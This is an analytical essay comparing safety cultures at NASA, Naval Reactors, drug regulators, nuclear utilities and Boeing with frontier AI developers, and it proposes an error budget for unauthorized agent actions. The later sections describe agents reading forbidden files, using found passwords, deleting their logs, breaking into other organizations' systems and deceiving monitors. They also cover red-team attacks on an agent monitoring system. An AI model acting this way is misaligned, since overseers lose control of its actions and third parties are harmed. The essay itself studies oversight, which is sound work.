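On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed Apollo capsule at Cape Kennedy. The rocket held no fuel, so NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which nylon and many other ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably in faulty wiring. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died.

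NASA had promised to land people on the Moon before 1970, and the capsule showed signs of haste. The official inquiry found that the contractor had delivered it with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 after delivery. Five months before the fire, the crew had raised concerns about the amount of flammable material in the cabin with the spacecraft's manager, Joseph Shea. He ordered a clean-up but did not make sure it happened. Earlier capsules had gone through similar oxygen tests without catching fire, which made the danger easier to overlook.

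The Columbia board described NASA's safety organization as a "loose federation" run by contractors and project offices. After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw.

NASA kept astronauts on the ground for more than 20 months. Its engineers designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad, and set fire to full-size mock-ups to see which materials burned. George Low, who replaced Shea, chaired a board that controlled every change to the spacecraft, so that people knew what they were flying even though the technology was new. By his account, the board met 90 times before the first landing and approved 1,341 of 1,697 proposed changes.

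The halt hurt NASA's position in the race less than it might have, because Soviet crewed flights soon stopped too. In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz capsule crashed, and no other cosmonaut flew for 18 months. NASA had grounded its own crews before the crash, but Soviet crews did not pull ahead while it waited.

By August 1968 the race looked close again. American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon, and NASA's lunar lander was late. NASA planned to send Apollo 8 around the Moon in December without a lander, on a type of rocket that had flown only twice. On the second flight the rocket had shaken violently and two engines had shut down early. Engineers traced the faults and tested the fixes on the ground, and managers waited for another crew to try out the capsule in Earth orbit before giving final approval. The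 mission was still an enormous risk, but bad results from the ground tests or the orbital flight could have stopped it.

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, and five more landings followed by the end of 1972. No astronaut died on Apollo's 11 crewed flights, but that is too few flights to rule out a risk of death as high as about one in four per flight.

Apollo 13 is the awkward case. Weeks before its launch in April 1970, an oxygen tank would not empty normally after a rehearsal. Engineers boiled the oxygen off with the tank's heater, which damaged the wiring inside, and NASA then flew the tank anyway. It exploded on the way to the Moon, and the crew barely got home. NASA had worked around an anomaly it didn't understand, after it had already won the race to the Moon.

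Apollo was reactive before the fire and noticeably more proactive in the two years after it, while NASA was still racing. That counts against the strong reading of the pessimistic argument, but the evidence is mostly about engineering. *NASA Cultures* notes that the 1967 inquiry blamed poor engineering practice alone and, unlike the later shuttle inquiries, did not examine management as a separate cause. The improvement also did not last. In 2003 NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this did not reflect reality.

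### Faster, better, cheaper

In 1992 NASA's new administrator, Daniel Goldin, began asking for robotic missions that were "faster, better, cheaper". Small teams would build simple spacecraft quickly, and NASA would accept some failures. NASA launched 15 of the 16 missions usually counted as part of this approach and cancelled the other, Clark, in 1998.

| Year of launch | Launched | Failed | Which failed |
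|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 | 0 | |
| 1996 | 4 | 0 | |
| 1997 | 1 | 1 | Lewis |
| 1998 | 5 | 1 | Mars Climate Orbiter |
| 1999 | 4 | 3 | Mars Polar Lander, Deep Space 2, WIRE |

Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which put a small rover on Mars in 1997. Four of the last five failed, all in 1999. If five failures fell at random among 15 missions, at least four would be among the last five only about 1.7% of the time. Deep Space 2 travelled with Mars Polar Lander, and counting them as one mission raises the figure to about 4%. People also chose the split between early and late missions after seeing the results, but bad luck is still not a very convincing explanation.

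Mars Climate Orbiter failed because one team's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds and another team's software read the numbers as newton-seconds. Each firing was counted at less than a quarter of its true effect. The spacecraft passed about 57 km above Mars but needed to stay at least 80 km up to survive. Navigators had noticed that their figures did not agree, but they raised it informally and nobody resolved it. The inquiry blamed the unit error and also found that the navigation team was too small and communication was poor.

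A prelaunch test should have revealed that Mars Polar Lander's software could register the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Engineers corrected the wiring and did not repeat the full test. Many of the contractor's staff worked 60 hours a week, and a few worked 80.

A broader inquiry led by Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, concluded that the orbiter and lander project was underfunded by at least 30%. Managers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory took what headquarters meant as goals to be orders they could not negotiate, so they did not make clear how much risk they were taking. Because cost, launch date, rocket and scientific aims were all fixed, managers could adjust only the chance of failure.

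Howard McCurdy, a political scientist who wrote a history of these missions, thinks the approach was sound. The early teams were small and close-knit enough to catch mistakes without many formal checks. In his view, later managers cut cost and time faster than they cut complexity, and let that teamwork weaken. He also notes that all 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, NASA's large mission to Saturn. It can be sensible to accept losing a few cheap probes in order to fly more of them, because nobody is aboard, but a company whose failures can hurt strangers has no right to accept failures for the same reason.

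### Comparing the three programmes

| | Naval Reactors, 1948–1962 | Apollo after the fire, 1967–1972 | Low-cost spacecraft, 1992–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | New at first, then mostly water-cooled reactors | New machines, with strict control of changes | New spacecraft on nearly every mission |
| Slack | High priority for money and staff | Large budget, and five months to spare at the first landing | Very little on the lost Mars missions |
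| Freedom to halt | Rickover could halt work but sometimes refused | Crews grounded for more than 20 months | A missed Mars launch meant waiting 26 months |
| Rivalry | Soviet Navy, some years behind | Soviet Moon programme, close until late 1968 | None that mattered |
| Outcome | No reactor accident | Six landings and one near-disaster | Nine of the first ten succeeded, then four of five failed |

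Naval Reactors weakens the part of premise 2 that requires a stable technology, because its engineers looked for faults methodically before anyone had run such a reactor. It does not show that an organization can earn a high-reliability record without a stable technology, because Naval Reactors earned most of its own record after its designs had settled. Apollo weakens premise 3, because NASA was racing and still had the money and freedom to stop crewed flights for 20 months. But taxpayers kept funding NASA during the pause, and an AI company has no guarantee of funding if it pauses.

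The low-cost spacecraft support the claim in premise 2 that slack is required. They also complicate premise 3, because a budget and a launch date were enough to use up NASA's slack without a race. AI companies that agreed to slow down together could still underfund their safety teams by 30%.

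## Regulators or internal culture as the source of a safety record

If AI companies agreed to slow down, something would still have to make each of them use the extra time well. Drug companies have regulators for that. Naval Reactors also has an excellent safety record, though it largely supervises itself. At least three explanations could account for a good safety record, and they make different predictions.

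- Regulators cause it, because companies fear punishment. Companies under one strict regulator should then have similar records whatever their internal habits, and the records should get worse when the regulator weakens.
- Internal culture causes it. Organizations under the same rules should then differ a lot, and a careful one should stay safe when nobody is watching.
- Regulation makes the culture affordable. Many managers would like to be careful but fear losing to a rival who isn't, and a rule that binds every rival removes that fear. Competing companies should then be most careful where the rules bind them all. An organization without rivals could be careful without any rule, though it might not bother.

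### Two tests from drug regulation

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide without a prescription in West Germany in 1957. West German law did not require the company to show a regulator that the drug was safe before selling it. Thousands of children there were born with malformed limbs and other damage before the company withdrew the drug in November 1961.

In September 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept sending the application back as incomplete. At first she thought the safety evidence was poor, and later she asked about reports of nerve damage. Merrell had meanwhile given doctors more than two million tablets as an experimental drug, and 17 children harmed by the drug are known to have been born in the country.

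Merrell was as eager to sell the drug as Grünenthal, so company culture doesn't explain the difference well. This is strong evidence for the regulator hypothesis. But the law alone would not have been enough, because a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. A less stubborn reviewer might have let thalidomide through, so the regulator's own culture also mattered.

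Regulators can also be in a hurry. Since 1992 the FDA has worked to deadlines for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds that a drug later received the most serious kind of warning were 4.4 times as high.

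The FDA replied that the data contained errors and that its own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and maintained that the pattern survived. Even if it did, difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be more likely to reach the deadline. The study is therefore suggestive at best. If the deadlines do cause the problems, reviewers of hazardous products need slack as much as manufacturers do.

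### Nuclear sites and the 737 MAX

After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades privately among the chief executives, and the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990.

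The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shares the credit with the industry, because it tightened its own rules over the same years. INPO also needed the commission's help with difficult members. It complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The utility's two top executives left the next year.

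Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees a similar shared interest among AI developers. But most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could teach one another without losing customers. AI companies would be helping direct competitors, and under the third hypothesis, such competition makes voluntary care expensive.

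Comparing the Energy Department's weapons sites with Naval Reactors is a better test of culture, because both largely regulate themselves and neither has commercial rivals. The department regulates nuclear safety at its own weapons sites, and its outside safety board can only advise it, so it was free to abandon the ventilation upgrade at Los Alamos. Naval Reactors belongs partly to the same department and is outside the board's jurisdiction, yet it has the better record. Much of the difference probably comes from internal practices such as training and direct reporting. Some of it may come from the work, since running many similar reactors is easier to standardize than running a laboratory.

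Boeing faced weak supervision and fierce competition. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Airbus had announced a new version of its A320, and Boeing responded by modifying the 737 instead of designing a new plane. Regulators could then certify the result as a variant, which saved time and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The modified plane included software called MCAS that could push its nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the certification work to Boeing and overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Two crashes of the modified plane killed 346 people.

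This fits the regulator hypothesis, but Boeing's internal judgement was failing at the same time, so the case cannot separate the two causes. The case also shows a weakness in the third hypothesis, because the law required both Airbus and Boeing to get their planes certified, and competition still drove Boeing towards the cheapest way of meeting the rules. A shared rule protects a careful company only if someone independent checks that its rivals comply.

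No single hypothesis explains all these cases. Regulators seem able to prevent some of the worst conduct, and culture seems to account for large differences between organizations that regulators treat alike. The third hypothesis is plausible but has the least direct support, because none of the cases lets us compare a rule that binds one company with the same rule binding all its rivals. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it made alone and later dropped, probably comes closest to a test.

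### The rules in December 2026

Frontier developers now face several kinds of outside pressure, but most of it is weak.

| Measure | Who is covered | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal of the model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
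| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with a more limited arrangement at OpenAI | A critical report |

The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply, and it is unusual in calling for a "healthy risk culture". It suggests that managers let staff challenge decisions about severe risks, that safety assessors have enough independence, and that companies survey staff anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

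These are close to the habits Hudson described at the top of his ladder. But Silbey's objection to surveys applies here too, and a company could run the survey every year without ever delaying a release because of the answers.

California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties. Illinois has passed its own law.

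The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

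The EU can take a model off its own market, but none of these measures clearly lets an official halt a training run in the United States. Much of the race happens in training and internal use, before a model has any customers. A developer that slows down at that stage has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

### What embedded evaluators have done

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and compared them to the supervisors some banking regulators place inside banks. Five weeks later, six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools.

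CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of that access. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with less access have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval.

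METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work before this, so there is some evidence of what outsiders can find. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. In May METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

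The most important review, published on 5 November, produced METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR, an outsider, had therefore given the public important information that Anthropic's own report had not made clear.

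But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but the public still has to trust METR on a very important conclusion.

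McCandlish also said that this review was separate from the embedded team and had started well before it. The new arrangement is therefore still largely untested.

OpenAI allowed less in its summer pilot, for which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks, with an escort. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

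Both companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who is too harsh may not get invited back. METR takes no payment for its reviews, which helps, although developers give it free use of their models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two impossible for now. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

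It is hard to tell whether these reviews have changed any large decision. On the day METR published its November findings, McCandlish promised new safety steps within weeks, and Amodei announced the training delay on the 30th. Outside scrutiny may have contributed to the delay, or Anthropic may have been planning it anyway.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei published five principles for federal legislation along with the delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and InfoCom describe them:

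1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).
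5. If a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards, the government could stop its training or use.

States could set stricter rules, and a company that followed the law would still be liable for harm it caused.

The proposal almost directly applies the third hypothesis. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, and Amodei wants a wait at least four times as long for everybody. An American law can't bind Chinese developers, so he also wants tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. He argues that a bigger American lead would give companies room to be careful. The plan therefore depends on keeping Chinese developers behind, which may be harder than passing the law.

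The law may also be some way off. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the Democratic Congress due in January improves the chances of a bill passing, but President Trump could veto it.

Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

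Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which seems a fair test.

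### Entrenchment and paperwork

A common objection to safety rules is that they protect the companies already in the lead. A compliance cost of $10 million a year, for example, would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Laws like California's try to avoid this problem by exempting companies below a revenue threshold, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. A large customer or investor might still demand the same paperwork from a small company.

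The objection is reasonable, but entrenchment might also make the race less dangerous, since a race with fewer teams is generally safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. However, the model leaves out lobbying. Two dominant companies would influence their regulator more easily than five struggling ones, and the FAA's relationship with Boeing shows how such influence can weaken oversight.

Rules may also lead companies to produce documents without making their models safer. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Their argument applies most strongly to the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests and thresholds. It applies less to the waiting period, since a regulator can enforce a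 60-day wait without understanding the model.

Trout thinks insurers could look beyond the paperwork because they would be risking their own money. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic harm, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own jointly, much as the utilities do. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea, but he acknowledges that insurers' record is mixed. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper or to hide information.

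### Whether a supervised culture can be generative

If shopkeepers want Sundays off but fear losing customers to the shop next door, a law that closes every shop lets them all rest. They would work Sundays again if the law were repealed, even though they really do want the day off. A shopkeeper who would rather open, by contrast, closes only when an inspector is in the street.

A developer could be like either of them. Hudson's description of the generative stage doesn't require people to keep looking for warnings once all outside support is gone. If a law gives all developers 60 days, a company whose staff spend that time looking for problems that no rule mentions could be generative, while one whose staff spend it completing the required forms is calculative, however good the forms are. The first company's culture would be genuine even if it were fragile enough to collapse without the law.

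Embedded evaluators could help distinguish companies whose safety record comes from internal culture from those that depend on supervision. When they find a problem, they could record whether staff had already reported it and whether anyone had acted. If staff had already reported 18 of 20 problems, the record would be mostly due to culture, whereas if nobody inside had raised 18 of them, it would be mostly due to supervision. These figures would somewhat overstate theContribution of culture, since people tend to report more when they know an outsider is reading the same logs.

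## Error budgets and other ways to trade speed against reliability

Software companies count failures to decide whether to release anything new that week. Google does this with an error budget, which is an agreed amount of failure. Once a team has used it up, new releases stop until reliability recovers. The method is relevant to racing laboratories because Google designed it for teams that want to keep releasing quickly.

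### How an error budget works

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, describes the steps:

1. Product managers choose a reliability target, such as 99.9%.
2. A monitoring system measures how reliable the service actually is.
3. The gap between the target and perfection is the budget, and every failure uses some of it.
4. While some budget remains, the team can release new features.
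5. When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing and works on reliability.

A 99.9% reliability target allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days. A 99.99% target allows 4.3 minutes, which is barely enough time to alert an engineer. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a very large service is nearly always working. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them.

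Google wants a team to beat its reliability target only slightly, because a team that beats it easily could have released more features. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99% would save $900 in lost revenue. If the improvement costs more than $900, Google would leave the service as it is. Sandia's weapon designers similarly gave no extra credit for exceeding the safety limit. But Google's calculation includes only the company's own losses, so it would not work for a failure that mostly hurts strangers.

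### Who enforces the freeze

Google judges its product developers mainly on speed and its site reliability engineers, who keep services running, mainly on reliability. Without an error budget, the two groups argue about each release, and the better negotiators may win. A budget gives the developers their own reason to be careful, since another outage could delay their next launch. Google concedes that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

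*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives sample rules for an imaginary mobile game. If the game has overspent its error budget for the past four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or about what to do.

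A freeze of this kind puts less of a burden on individuals than stop-work authority does. Nobody has to halt work in front of an impatient manager, because the managers agreed to the rule before they knew which launch it would delay. But an executive still makes the final decision, and may want the launch as much as anyone.

Google does not appear to have published how often executives override a freeze. Under the full penalty, if one outage uses the whole month's budget in a day, the team should release nothing for a month, until the outage drops out of the calculation. Google Cloud (2018) admitted that this "may not be acceptable" in practice and recommended at least slowing releases drastically. A team that keeps running out of budget can also choose a looser target. That is reasonable if users don't mind the failures, but it lets a team escape a freeze without fixing anything.

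### Fast teams and stable teams

DORA, a research programme that joined Google Cloud in 2018, argues that software teams do not have to trade speed for stability, because the best teams have both. This is a stronger claim than the error budget requires.

The evidence comes from surveys. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. DORA recruited them through blog posts, emails and social media, and used survey panels to reach groups it would otherwise have missed. It measured speed by how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measured instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes after an incident.

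DORA then sorted the respondents into seven groups. Two groups, with about 40% of respondents between them, combined speed with low instability, and DORA concluded that the trade-off is "a myth". The data show that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a particular team can speed up without becoming less stable. Similarly, fit runners are faster than unfit ones and less tired after a mile, but any runner gets more tired by running faster.

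DORA also reports that Westrum's generative type predicts performance. According to its guide, DORA asks people to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree with six statements about their team, then averages the ratings to get a culture score. One of the statements is "Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news".

Teams with generative cultures had 30% higher organizational performance, according to Waydev's *State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023), a software vendor's summary of that year's findings. The survey had nearly 3,000 respondents (DX, *2023 DORA Report*, 2023). But DORA's 2025 definition of organizational performance covers things like profitability, market share and customer satisfaction. A company could score well on all of these while its products endangered people who never bought them.

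The same people also rate both the culture and the results, so someone who enjoys work may give high marks to both. People may also be kinder to their colleagues when the company is doing well. Self-reports can be badly wrong even about a person's own work. DORA cites a METR study in which AI tools slowed software developers down by 19%, but the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

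DORA's findings are therefore modest evidence that open communication is compatible with commercial success, which is relevant to executives who fear that safety culture will slow them down, but they are not evidence that a generative culture prevents accidents. The six statements also mostly concern a person's own team, whereas the sandbox warning in the fictional case had to be passed between several teams.

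### AI coding tools

DORA's surveys of AI coding tools give some evidence that the trade-off is real. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery speed and 7.2% higher instability. By 2025, greater adoption was associated with higher speed, but still with greater instability. Harvey (2025), the head of the programme, wrote in the review *DORA 2025* that AI improves speed "often at the cost of stability".

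DORA shows the 2025 effect sizes only in a chart whose scale ends at 0.20 standard deviations, so they are probably modest. DORA also tested the common defence of AI tools that faster repairs make up for the extra failures, and found no evidence for it. Unstable delivery was still associated with worse products and more burnout among heavy users of AI.

Records from company systems avoid some of the problems of self-report. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion article, cites two years of data that Faros AI collected from about 22,000 developers. Over that time, the chance that a code change would cause an incident more than tripled, and the number of changes that teams accepted without review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells tools for measuring software teams, so it benefits when companies worry about these problems, and other things may have changed over the two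 years.

More changes can cause a service to exceed its error budget even if each change is as safe as before. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Suppose a service has 100 failures a month, exactly its limit, and 70 of them come from changes. If AI doubles the number of changes, those 70 become 140, and the total rises to 170. The team has to halve the failure rate per change to get back to 100. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how one company in this position revised its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo releases.

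Such work takes time away from new features. According to DORA's June 2026 report on the financial return from AI coding tools, summarized in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), many organizations become less productive and less stable when they first adopt the tools. Developers have more code to check, and testing and approval become the bottleneck, as with the overloaded reviewer in the queueing example. Frontier developers have more reason than most to expect this because they use AI to write most of their code.

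### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

In a staged rollout, a team gives a new release to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first stage a canary. With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version if the canary's error rate exceeds a set limit.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute and has a 99.9% target. It can fail 43,200 requests in 30 days. A new release has a fault that makes half of all requests fail.

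| How the team releases it | Requests reaching the new version | Time until the old version is back | Failed requests | Share of the monthly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, with staff restoring the old version | 1,000 a minute | 60 minutes | 30,000 | 69% |
| To 1% of requests, with automatic rollback | 10 a minute | 10 minutes | 50 | 0.1% |

The team that uses a canary could make the same mistake hundreds of times without using up its error budget, so it can release often.

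In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once instead of in stages, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The company then promised to release such updates in stages.

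Canaries are much worse at finding rare faults. In the example above, the canary handles only 100 requests in ten minutes. If the fault affected one request in 10,000, there would be about a 99% chance that none of those 100 requests triggered it. The team can run the canary for longer, which makes the trial slower, or send it more requests, which makes the trial riskier.

This method only partly suits frontier models. A developer can control how many people use a new model and which tools it may operate. Software teams also keep each change small so that they can find the cause when something breaks. But a newly trained model can differ from the last one in thousands of ways, and the developer cannot release those differences one at a time. Rollback is also limited, because restoring the previous model does not undo what the new one has already done, such as sending emails.

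### What an error budget needs

An error budget works well when failures are frequent, observable, bounded and reversible. Some of the failures that most worry AI developers lack at least one of these properties.

| Failures must be | Why | A failure that does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | The count has to rise before something terrible happens | A model helps someone build a biological weapon |
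| Observable | People can count only the failures they detect | An agent deletes the record of what it did |
| Bounded | One failure must not outweigh years of good service | An agent shuts down a hospital's computers |
| Reversible | The service has to be able to recover during the freeze | A thief copies the model |

Google's *Embracing Risk* recognizes this problem in ordinary software. It compares two faults in a contacts app. In the first, some profile pictures fail to load, and engineers can fix the fault while the app keeps running. In the second, the app shows one user's private contacts to another. The second fault might produce no more errors than the first, but Google says it could justify taking the whole service down.

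Rare failures cause the most trouble because a clean record provides little evidence about them. By the calculation used for the space shuttle, 1,000 runs without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A developer would need about three million clean runs to rule out a rate above one in a million, or about 4.7 million runs in total if one failed.

Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is one in ten million per run, and the developer's agents complete a million runs a month. Each month has about a 90% chance of passing without a catastrophe, and a year has about a 30% chance. During a year without one, the budget for catastrophes would stay untouched, so Google's rules would let the team take more risks. The rules would trigger a freeze only after the first catastrophe had happened.

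### A budget for unauthorized agent actions

A developer could instead count smaller events that might come before a catastrophe. One candidate is unauthorized agent actions, meaning anything an agent does outside the written permissions for its task. These happen often enough to count, and many do no lasting damage.

The limits below are invented for a hypothetical developer whose agents complete two million runs every four weeks, where a run is one task from start to finish.

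| Severity | Example | Limit | Response when agents exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An agent reads a file outside its assigned folder | 50 per million runs, or 100 in four weeks | No new models, tools or permissions until the rate recovers |
| Serious | An agent uses a password it found and was not given | 1 per million runs, or 2 in four weeks | Agents lose that kind of access until staff explain the events |
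| Severe | An agent enters another organization's systems | None | The developer withdraws the model, and an outsider must agree before it returns |

The last row is a rule for halting rather than a budget, because no break-ins at other companies should be allowed. It serves the same purpose as Google's decision to take down the contacts app.

The middle row differs from Google's practice for another reason. A freeze on new releases makes sense for a website because changes cause most outages and the version already running is usually sound. But if the trouble comes from the model already in use, a freeze leaves that model running with all its permissions, so the developer has to take away its access or return to an older model.

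Such a budget would have some advantages for a company in a race. Executives would agree to the limits before they knew which launch was at stake. The capability teams would want fewer unauthorized actions too, because those actions would delay their own next model. A freeze would also create slack, at least temporarily, since people who cannot release anything have more time to investigate.

### Undetected events

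The hardest number to obtain is the share of unauthorized actions that the monitoring misses. If the logs show 80 minor events but the monitor catches only 40% of them, there were probably about 200, which is twice the developer's limit of 100. If the limit applied only to detected events, the company with the worst monitor would be allowed to release the most.

The developer could estimate the monitor's detection rate by having staff stage 200 unauthorized actions without telling the people who run the monitor. If the monitor caught 160, its detection rate would be 80%, and the developer would divide the logged count by 0.8 before comparing it with the limit. The correction works better for careless agents than for deceptive ones, because staff can stage only the tricks they have thought of.

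People could also read a random sample of complete runs. To confirm a rate below 50 per million, reviewers would need to read about 60,000 runs and find nothing. At five minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 31 people. An older model could do much of the reading, but it might miss the same things as the monitor.

Even an accurate count of minor events may not predict severe ones. BP's injury rates did fall before the Texas City explosion, but they were a poor measure of the danger in the plant. Similarly, agents that rarely open the wrong file might still attack another company when a task is difficult enough. The developer would have to check whether the two kinds of event rise and fall together, and that would require more severe events than anyone should accept.

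### Ways to game the limit

A team under pressure could also meet the limit without making its agents safer, most easily by adding harmless runs. If agents commit 100 minor violations in a million difficult runs, they are at twice the limit. Another million runs correcting spelling mistakes would bring the rate down to 50 per million. Separate limits for different tasks and levels of access would prevent this.

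Managers could widen the agents' permissions, so that an action that counted as a violation in May is allowed in June. Sometimes that would be sensible, because the old permissions were too narrow. An auditor could recalculate May's violation rate under June's rules to see how much of the improvement came from the rule change.

Exemptions for tests would be especially dangerous. Thurgood's sample policy lets a team keep building features if testers used up the error budget, which is fair when engineers have overloaded a game on purpose. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and so did the intrusions by Claude models in 2026. An AI developer that didn't count incidents in tests would miss some of the worst things its agents had done.

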